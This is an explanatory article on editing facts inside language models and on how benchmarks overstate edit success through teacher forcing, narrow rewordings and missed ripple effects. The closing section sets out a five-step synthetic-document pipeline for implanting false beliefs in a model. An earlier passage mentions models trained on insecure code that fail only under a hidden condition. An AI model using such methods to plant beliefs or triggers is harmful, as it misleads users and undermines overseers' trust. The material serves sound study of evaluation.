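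Keeping a record of each edit is safer. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that stores each update and, when a fact changes again, removes the old update before making a new one, which keeps conflicting versions of the fact from accumulating in the weights. If the model has been edited only once, subtracting the stored update restores the original matrix, apart from rounding. After several edits, removing an earlier update also affects the later ones, because they were calculated for weights that included it. If Δ₁ is the removed update and k₂ is the key of a later edit, that edit's value is off by Δ₁k₂. The error is small when the two edits' subjects have little in common and largest when they are the same, so removing an incorrect edit about a company's owner could disrupt a correct one about its chief executive.

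## Correcting real errors and asking again

An edit can leave the rest of a model intact and still fail to correct anything. CounterFact can't test for this, because its edits replace true answers with false ones. In a realistic test, researchers first show that the model is wrong, then correct it and question it again in several ways.

Huang and colleagues built such a test, HalluEditBench. They collected 143,557 facts on 26 topics from Wikidata in September 2024, leaving out questions with more than one right answer, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the facts into questions, put them to three models, and kept the ones each model got wrong, which came to 12,619 for Llama-2-7B, 13,210 for Llama-3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-7B. About 2,000 errors per model went into the benchmark. Each model scores 0% on its own set before editing, so any right answer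 afterward is due to the edit.

GPT-4o then wrote further questions about each fact. Llama-3-8B, for example, had named "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago.

| Type of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Rewording | What is the country's highest peak called? | El Cerro del Aripo |
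| Yes or no | Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes |
| Yes or no | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point? | No |
| Multiple choice | Kilimanjaro, Everest, El Cerro del Aripo or Pierrepont Hill? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Reversed | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Pressure | Your answer was wrong. Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes |

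The benchmark also has questions that need the corrected fact as one step of an inference, which is a separate problem.

### What the corrected models answered

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods. Five change or add weights: ROME, MEMIT, LoRA and two ways of fine-tuning a single layer, FT-L and FT-M. The other two don't change the original weights. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE stores the corrected questions and overrides the output of one layer when a new question is close enough to a stored one.

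GRACE and ICE did best on the original questions, followed by LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. FT-M had scored almost 100% on zsRE with Llama-2, but it corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama-2 and Mistral. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount.

Results were worse on the other question types. Even before editing, the models answered some of these questions correctly, so whether an error appeared often depended on how the question was asked. Every method except ICE lowered the average score on these questions or raised it only slightly. GRACE, the best method on the original questions, scored below the unedited model on all five types. A correction that works on the original question may therefore not help a user who asks differently, and may sometimes leave them worse off.

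Edits also changed answers to questions about the same subject that were unrelated to the edited fact, such as what the capital of Trinidad and Tobago is. On Llama-3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and ICE kept fewer than 40% of these answers. This fits what Takahashi and colleagues found in small models trained on invented facts.

In the pressure test, the researchers told the model up to ten times in a row that its answer was wrong and asked each time whether the corrected fact was true. On Llama-2, performance dropped quickly for all methods. On Llama-3 and Mistral, it stayed almost constant for ROME and MEMIT but dropped for ICE and GRACE. But the right answer in this test is always "Yes", so a model that had just become more likely to agree would look robust.

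### How a test can supply the answer

Edits correct few real errors, yet earlier papers reported success rates close to 100%, partly because they used a scoring method called teacher forcing. Normally a model chooses each token based on what it has already written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing instead gives the model the question and the complete right answer together, then records what the model would have predicted at each position. Each prediction therefore follows the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

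Suppose that an edit of the Trinidad answer has failed, and treat each word as one token:

| Text the test supplies | Model's top choice | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Pierreport | El | No |
| Question + "El" | Cerro | Cerro | Yes |
| Question + "El Cerro" | del | del | Yes |
| Question + "El Cerro del" | Aripo | Aripo | Yes |

The model scores 75%, but the test supplied the first word, which was the only hard one. Without that word, the model would write "Pierreport" and continue with "Hill", which is the old error.

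An edited model can also get a perfect score and still give a wrong answer. A perfect score means that each token of the right answer is the model's top choice after the correct earlier tokens. Given the same question, a model that always picks its top choice will therefore write those tokens on its own. But the test checks only those tokens, and the model may keep writing after them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon. The target was "April 1st", and the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The test counts this answer as correct because it ignores everything after "April 1st".

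### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues measured how much conventional tests overstate editing success. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models only on the questions they had got wrong. On Llama-2-7B, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors when the model wrote its answers freely, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. GRACE and WISE, which store edits outside the original weights, lowered the average by correcting only 1% and 22%, respectively. FT-M, ROME and MEMIT corrected 55–61%.

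The new questions were not much harder than the old ones. Free generation also lowered the average to 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact. The researchers then changed the test one step at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the new questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
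| Teacher forcing, question alone | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Short instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model writes its own tokens, up to the target's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer, with no credit for partial matches | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

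Every method except GRACE lost the most points when the model was left to end its own answer. GRACE lost most of its score when the words "Please answer the question" were added before the question. This may explain how it could rank first in HalluEditBench, which repeated the original question unchanged.

The scoring in the final row is somewhat harsh because the judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong. A model fails if it names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then repeats the name several times. Such a model has learned the fact but not when to stop, which is a real defect but a different one from giving the old answer.

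Free generation also has scoring problems. A common shortcut is to search the generated text for the right answer. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand and found that this produces false matches, especially in long outputs. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", an edited model wrote about the Italian parliament and only later mentioned Rome as his birthplace, and the search counted "Rome" as a success. This helps explain why MEMIT scored higher on CounterFact with the text search than with the token-by-token test.

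Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections one after another. The three models edited with FT-M then answered an average of 40.5% of the corrected questions correctly, while the other methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, so the small denominator that causes its single-edit collapses can't explain its low score here.

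### Rewordings in the tests of 2026

Some recent papers have adopted free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from both free generation and teacher forcing, because teacher forcing overstates how usable an edit is. Newer methods do much better on the original prompt than the ones Yang and colleagues tested, but rewordings remain a problem.

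In *KLOD* (August 2026), a method called LocFT-BF made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. On a sample of 500, the model wrote the new answer to 99.8% of the edit prompts but only 53% of the rewordings. *ALOE* (September 2026) introduces a method that scored at least 95.5% on edit prompts across three models and three benchmarks, and changed at most 2% of unrelated answers. It scored between 22% and 47% on rewordings. A method that changes so few unrelated answers may also be treating many rewordings as unrelated.

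Models that reason before answering add a further difficulty. *CRANE* (2026) tested editing on such models that handle images as well as text. Fine-tuning and LoRA changed the weights enough for edits to carry over to other questions, but they also destroyed the format of the models' reasoning. Methods that avoided this damage produced edits that did not carry over.

### The old answer in another format

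A reworded question still requires the model to produce the corrected answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used true-or-false questions instead in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They edited Qwen2.5-7B with statements from CounterFact, such as that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 93% of the edit prompts, but its true-or-false answers agreed with the edits only 37% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model evidently still leaned towards its old knowledge when it didn't have to produce the answer itself.

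They also tested negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Llama-3-8B, edited with MEMIT, completed 69% of these with the new answer, and 98% of the ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits tie the subject's name to the new answer, largely regardless of the words in between. The results vary more than they suggest. All nine methods they tried did badly on negated prompts from CounterFact and zsRE, but on those from WikiCounterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer at most 8% of the time. Unedited models also handle negation poorly, as the question about Fermi and Einstein showed, so editing may not cause every failure.

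Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama-3-8B with 1,000 zsRE facts and gave it multiple-choice questions that listed both the old and new answers. In one case, the model gave the corrected answer, "DC Universe", to an open-ended question but chose its old answer, "New Gods", from the list.

| Model | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, free generation | New answer, multiple choice |
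|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The unedited model matched 45.7% of the tokens without knowing the answer. AlphaEdit's corrections held up in multiple choice. RLEdit and UltraEdit hardly changed which answer the model picked, although RLEdit made it write the new answer nearly three-quarters of the time. In the paper's text, both score below the unedited model, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the conclusion is the same.

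A document in the prompt can also bring an error back. Gu and colleagues placed a passage supporting the model's old answer before the question. With AlphaEdit, the share of new answers fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same kind of passage. People generally want a model to use the documents they give it, so this isn't purely a failure of the edit. But a company that corrects a model and then lets it search old web pages should expect the old answer to return.

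Users can apply pressure in more elaborate ways than saying that the answer is wrong. One prompt in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) contains a user's insistence on the old fact, then an apology in which the model appears to concede, and then a request for the answer again.

Asking about facts may not reveal every kind of damage, either. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice questions as well after 1,000 cautious LoRA edits as it had before them, but it became substantially worse at judging which of several retrieved documents to believe.

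### What 3,000 clean answers establish

Suppose someone corrects GPT-J's answer about Bell Labs, draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send about the company, and never sees "Google" again. If the error recurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing no recurrence in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

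If the error does not recur in 3,000 test prompts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one recurrence in more than 95% of such tests. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 recurrences in 100 million such queries. To lower the limit to 100 recurrences, the developer would need to test three million prompts without a single failure.

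The calculation assumes that the scoring catches every recurrence. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The result also depends on how the model chooses tokens. Huang and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable token, while chatbots often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If "Google" keeps a 2% probability as the first word of the answer, a test that always takes the most probable token will never show it, but users of a chatbot that picks at random will see it about once in every 50 answers.

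Above all, the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose that one query in 10,000 includes an old article naming the wrong owner, and that the model always repeats the error when given such an article. A random sample of 3,000 queries has a 74% chance of containing none of these, yet 100 million queries would include about 10,000, all answered wrongly. The overall error rate would be only 0.01%, which is within the 0.1% limit, but a customer who uses the model to summarise these old articles would get the wrong owner every time.

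The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code had a similar weakness. They almost always passed the standard questions but often failed when the instructions asked for a Python string. Asking more of the standard questions would not have revealed this. A tester has to think of the unusual condition and sample it separately, and the 3/n rule then applies only to that condition.

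### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, not just for a sample. In 2017, researchers proved properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove only that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. Verification is difficult because each neuron can be on or off, so in the worst case the number of combinations to check doubles with every neuron added.

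No existing method comes close to proving that a 200-billion-parameter language model will never again name Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Running the model shows how it answers one exact prompt under fixed settings, but there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. AlphaEdit has a proven guarantee, but it applies to a list of keys in one matrix rather than to the model's answers.

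Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. Someone would have to mathematically define which prompts ask about the owner of Bell Labs, in any language and with any document attached, and which answers repeat the mistake. "Google" is wrong as the owner's name but right in a sentence about an engineer who left Bell Labs to work there.

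## What should follow from a corrected fact

If an edit makes GPT-J answer that Nokia owns Bell Labs, several other answers should change too. The model should include Bell Labs when asked which laboratories Nokia owns. It should also name Nokia when a user asks who owns "Bell Telephone Laboratories", an older name for the same place, and it should say that the owner of Bell Labs has its headquarters in Finland. Other answers should stay the same, including that the transistor came from Bell Labs and that Google owns YouTube.

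Researchers call the changes that should follow from a corrected fact "ripple effects." Rewording the edited question does not test for them, because each one shows up in the answer to a different question.

### Six tests for one new sibling

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first broad test of such consequences. It contains 4,000 edits based on Wikidata: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

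| Criterion | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | Should now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Should now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Should now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Should now include Carminowe |
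| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Should still be his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Should stay the same |

It isn't always clear what should follow from a false fact. If an edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, one of them should get a new mother, since siblings normally share one. Cohen and colleagues list Prince's mother among the facts that should stay the same, but one of the logical rules they describe would give him Carminowe's mother.

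An edit counted only if the model gave the new answer to the original question, and the tests covered only related facts that the model had known beforehand. Failed edits and missing knowledge therefore don't explain the low scores. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% on the related facts, depending on the model and the set of facts. When a question used an alias for the subject, at least 87% of answers were correct in every setting. Logical consequences were much harder. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of them right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them, so more has to change.

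The researchers also read 200 failures for each of several models. After ROME edits, only 20–27% of the failures repeated the old answer. The rest were other answers, unrelated text or statements that the answer was unknown. The edits had mostly disturbed the related facts without updating them.

The models could often draw the right conclusions from a new fact when it was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

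Scores on RippleEdits are hard to compare across methods because each method is graded only on the edits it successfully installs. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, that number ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100, depending on the model and method. A method that installs only the easiest edits can therefore appear to update related facts well.

### Questions that need two facts

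*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that combine two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model must then say in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer used to be Emeryville, where Pixar is, and should now be Beijing.

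The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact. They wrote three versions of each question and counted the case as correct if the model answered at least one correctly. The figures are percentages for GPT-J, and they scored the unedited model against the original answers.

| Method | All the single facts correct | Combined question, direct answer | Combined question, reasoning written out |
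|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J wasn't good at combining facts even before it was edited, but that explains only part of the drop. If it had combined the edited facts as well as the old ones, ROME's score would have been about 34% (0.846 × 40.5%) instead of 7.4%.

Edits based on real changes, such as a new British prime minister, gave a similar result. ROME and MEMIT installed all of these edits, but the edited models answered only 0.3% of the combined questions correctly without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised ROME's score to 11.3% and MEMIT's to 4.8%. MEND did far better, at 38.2%. The unedited model scored 46.8% on the old answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at the few relations in this set, which all concern who holds a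 position.

A more capable model did only a little better. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Llama-3-8B on a cleaned version of the benchmark. When it wrote out its reasoning, the model answered 18% of the questions correctly after MEMIT edits and 15% after ROME edits. Only about 7% of the answers followed the expected chain of facts, so the model reached many of its right answers by another route or by luck.

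The way these methods work suggests why writing out the steps helps. An edit about the prime minister makes "Rishi Sunak" the likely next words after a prompt about the office. To name the prime minister's wife directly, the model has to produce Sunak as an intermediate result and then look up his wife in later layers, even though his name is nowhere in the text. If it first writes that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak, it can recall his wife as it would in any other sentence about him.

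*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) similarly concludes, based partly on the internals of GPT-2 Large, that the edit changes the stored fact but not the pathways that use it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) examines the same problem in models trained on an invented network of facts. Running the same layers repeatedly helped these models learn to combine facts, but whether an edit carried over to two-step questions depended instead on whether the model had a separate memory for looking up facts.

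### The reversal curse

Models fail on reversed questions even when no editing method is involved. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model that had seen only the name followed by the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name when given the description.

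The loss explains much of this. Training on "Bell Labs is owned by Nokia" raises the probability of "Nokia" after "Bell Labs", but no term in the loss rewards the model for writing "Bell Labs" after "Nokia owns". Other training objectives can do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks using the text on both sides, answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, while Llama answered none. A fine-tuning method based on GLM's approach raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

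*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more training text doesn't remove the problem. Most facts appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens leave many of them stated in only one direction. The paper's remedy is to train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Someone editing a finished model can do something similar on a small scale by adding the reversed statement as a second edit, but only if they think to do so.

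### Edits that spread too far

An edit can also change more than it should. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns who the new president of the United States is and then names the same person as prime minister of the United Kingdom.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies. One has what the DNA double helix is at the top and the year of its discovery at the bottom. They then edited facts at each level with AlphaEdit and asked multiple-choice questions about the rest. Edits tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact was near the top. With more training examples per edit, the new answers could start to contradict the model's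 other knowledge. Historical facts were harder to change than facts in some other subjects.

All these tests use a set of related facts chosen in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) drops that restriction and examines which of the facts already stored in a model are most vulnerable to updates about something else. The finding in its title is consistent with the low scores for popular subjects in RippleEdits and with the greater damage from well-connected subjects that Takahashi and colleagues found in small models.

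The old fact can also remain alongside the new one. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), some models gave the new answer after further fine-tuning, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new one as correct. These updates would appear complete in a test that covered only the answers the model generates.

### Many models fit the same edit

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a general reason why consequences are so hard to get right. The three-weight model from the gradient-step example illustrates it. Suppose an edit requires prompt A, with the numbers (1, 1, 0), to score exactly 1. Any set of weights whose first two add up to 1 meets that requirement.

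| Weights | A (edited) | B (should be positive) | C (should be negative) | D (should be positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, −0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

All three models fit the edit perfectly, but only the one in the middle row is right about everything else. An editor who measures only the error on A can't tell them apart.

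For a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible piece of text.
2. The edit comes with one sentence, or a few. The loss depends only on the model's probabilities at the positions in those sentences.
3. A question about a consequence, such as who is married to the prime minister, is not among them.
4. Two models can therefore both have the lowest possible loss on the edit and still give opposite answers to that question.
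5. Fitting the edit, however well, guarantees nothing about the consequence.

Ye and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability, because the data don't determine which function the model should compute. They add that different weights can also compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but none of the answers. A user wouldn't notice the difference, but a later edit might work differently on the two versions.

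Training picks one of the many models that fit according to built-in preferences, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases. These come from the starting weights, the choice of layers and the way the method searches. In the example, a gradient step from the original weights (−1, 0, 0.5) ends at the first row because that is the solution closest to the starting point, whether or not it is right about B and C.

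The argument is correct, but it applies to all learning from examples. The original training didn't include most of the questions users ask, yet models answer many of them well. So the argument rules out a guarantee of success but doesn't show that failure is likely. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit also narrow the choice of edits by preserving the model's behaviour on other text. But this favours the old outputs, so it can't help the model learn a consequence of the new fact.

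One remedy is to include a fact's consequences in the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a version of AlphaEdit that derives related facts from logical rules and edits them together with the original one. Ye and colleagues object that this takes much more data and computation, when editing is meant to require little of either. It may also not be enough. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break news-like events into separate facts, which they edited into Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit. After they edited in one event, the model correctly answered 15% of the questions about what the event had changed, compared with 7% before the edit.

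### "Philadelphia" as a profession

Locate-then-edit methods build in preferences based on how models seem to recall facts. Ye and colleagues argue that these preferences are ambiguous, using MEMIT as an example. MEMIT changes what certain layers output when they receive the internal vector for the edited subject. If an edit changes the origin of the British musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, the model could fit the edit by learning to answer "Philadelphia" when someone asks where Hughes comes from, or by learning to favour "Philadelphia" whenever his name appears.

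The researchers tested this on EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts, with questions such as what Hughes's profession was. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the edit's new answer above the correct one.

| Model | Same subject, before | Same subject, after MEMIT | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
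| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 18.6 |

The edit did little harm to answers about other subjects when the question asked for the same kind of fact, such as where someone else came from. ROME also wrongly changed other answers about the edited subject in 51–67% of cases, and plain fine-tuning did so in 88–99.8%.

These figures measure only which of two answers the model ranks higher. After "The profession of Spike Hughes is", a model that assigns a higher probability to "Philadelphia" than to "musician" may still write a third word, so the figures don't show that MEMIT makes a model give the new answer to 70–75% of all questions about the subject. The jump from 2% to 73% is still too large to ignore, and it agrees with what Takahashi and colleagues found for ROME in small models.

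### One learning rate

An ordinary engineering setting can override even a carefully designed preference. To find the new vector for a subject, MEMIT uses gradient descent with a very high learning rate of 0.5, and shrinks the vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues note that most later methods, including PMET and AlphaEdit, reuse these settings from ROME and MEMIT. Researchers had little reason to question them, because the search was fast and the model answered the edited prompt correctly.

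The vectors from 1,031 edits to Llama-3.1-8B had lengths well outside the range that the unedited model produces, even after shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01, their lengths fell within that range.

The researchers then compared this slower version of plain MEMIT with MEMIT-LTI, a variant that kept the high learning rate but added three constraints to stop edits from overreaching. The slower version did better on every measure. It also had up to 100 search steps instead of 25, so the comparison changes two settings, although a search with such small steps needs more of them.

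The edit succeeds with either learning rate, but the two resulting models behave differently elsewhere, which is consistent with the non-identifiability argument. Some of the differences between published editing methods may therefore come from settings carried over from earlier work rather than from the ideas the papers propose.

### The same edits in an ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues also present evidence that the situation is better than these tests suggest. Most tests of consequences give the model an unfinished sentence and check the next few words. Developers train current models mainly for conversation, where a model usually works through a complicated question before answering.

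Each relation is like a function. One takes a person to their place of origin, and another takes a city to its famous food. To name the food associated with the city Spike Hughes comes from, the model applies the first function and then the second. The edit changes the first function's output for Hughes. If the second function and the model's ability to combine the two are intact, the model will give the right answer, even though the edit did not involve food. Ye and colleagues call this compositional generalization.

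To test this, the researchers made one edit at a time and asked the model two-step questions as ordinary chat messages, without telling it to reason step by step. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the answers from 0 to 5 for "factuality", meaning whether the answer used the new fact and drew the right conclusion from it. They converted the grades to a 0-to-100 scale.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
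|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

After a MEMIT edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B listed German, French, Italian and Romansh as the official languages of the station's country. The models scored low without an edit, which confirms that they got the new facts from the edits.

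ROME averaged 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, but most answers scored at one extreme or the other. The judge gave full marks to the 56.7% in which the model used the new fact and finished the chain, and zero to the 24.2% in which it didn't use the fact at all. Among the correct answers, 81% went through the steps in order, compared with 75% for the unedited model, so the edit hardly changed how the model approached such questions. Human graders scored 100 of the outputs, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the judge's.

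These results are much better than the 7–20% that the same two methods, ROME and MEMIT, achieved on MQuAKE, but the comparison is loose. MQuAKE's chains were longer and could involve up to four edits. Ye and colleagues also gave credit for using the new fact and were lenient about other errors. In its answer about the station, the model made up the detail that the station lies in the canton of Aargau. When another edit changed the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda* to Tamil, the model called the play a Tamil epic poem.

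They didn't ask the questions about the same subject again in chat. An edited model may reason correctly from Hughes's new home town and still get his profession wrong.

### Whether stronger reasoning makes the problem smaller

Ye and colleagues attribute the good results to models' growing ability to combine facts, and expect the results to improve as models do. Scores for ROME and MEMIT do rise with the general ability of the four models, but scores for fine-tuning and MEND don't rise steadily, since the smallest model did better than Llama-3.1-8B with both methods. Even with ROME, the smallest model scored nearly 50, and a model with 18 times as many parameters scored only 16 points more. Giving a model room to write out its answer seems to matter at least as much as using a stronger model. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that leading models recalled many more unedited facts when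 they could reason first.

Models that reason at length can also abandon an edited answer as they reason. He and colleagues give examples from edits to DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-8B. One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. When asked about this, the model wrote "Dagobert? Wait, no", and after more reasoning answered Clovis I, which is neither the new answer nor the true one. Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model began with Hornax, wrote that this was the Latin name for Hercules, and answered Hercules. After an edit to the name of Kanye West's child, the model strayed from the question and started discussing a character in a film.

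Such cases were common enough to affect the scores. In the later version of the study, Ren and colleagues report that after single ROME edits, this model gave the new answer to 36% of the edited questions and correctly answered 18% of the questions about consequences. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 43% and 9%. Ye and colleagues also saw this behaviour. In their example of an answer scored zero, the model states the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the old one.

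The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 18% and 65.8 comes from the reasoning. He and colleagues also stopped the reasoning model after 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers. They limited the ordinary chat models to 50 tokens, which leaves little room to work through two steps. This may partly explain why AlphaEdit, after a long sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B, scored 69% on the edited questions and under 9% on their consequences.

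A longer chain of reasoning gives the old fact more chances to come up. If a model has a 5% chance of producing the old fact each time it touches on the subject, the old fact will appear at least once in about 40% of answers that touch on the subject ten times. The outcome then depends on which version fits better with the model's other information. In *CRANE*, models that take images as input rejected an edited fact in their reasoning when the picture contradicted it, even though the edit had worked.

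Rejecting a false fact because a photograph contradicts it is good reasoning. The reasoning about Eteocles and Tau Herculis is also good, up to the point where the model fabricates something. Most of the edits in these experiments are false, so they conflict with other facts the model has learned, and a model that checks its answers carefully will tend to undo them. When a correction is true, those other facts can support it. For example, a model that has learned that Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent, the previous owner of Bell Labs, has a reason to keep the corrected answer when it rechecks.

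Facts that have changed since training are a harder case. All the training text about a former prime minister's time in office supports the old answer, so the new answer conflicts with that text much as a false edit would. MQuAKE includes real-world changes of this kind, but Zhong and colleagues used them to edit the weights of only one model, GPT-J, which had no training in reasoning.

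## Cakes at 450°F: training on thousands of documents

An edit made from one sentence doesn't specify how the model should answer questions about anything that sentence leaves out. Adding more text can help. If the training data includes recipes, oven manuals and kitchen safety rules written as if a new baking temperature were standard, the loss covers many of the fact's consequences as well as the fact itself, so the model has fewer ways to fit the data and still get those consequences wrong.

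Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this idea with false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that treat the claim as true.

The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number at 40,000 and changed only how varied the documents were. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the fact much less often to questions only indirectly related to it.

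### From a description to a training set

The method has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, which average about 500 tokens, and then criticise and revise them.
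4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the model to predict all of this text except the marker, as in its original training. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA adapters of rank 64.

The first step settles questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open. One of the false facts was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Someone has to decide whether this would change the length of the Earth's year, and the description can state the answer. The marker and the web pages in step 4 keep the model from bringing up cakes in every conversation.

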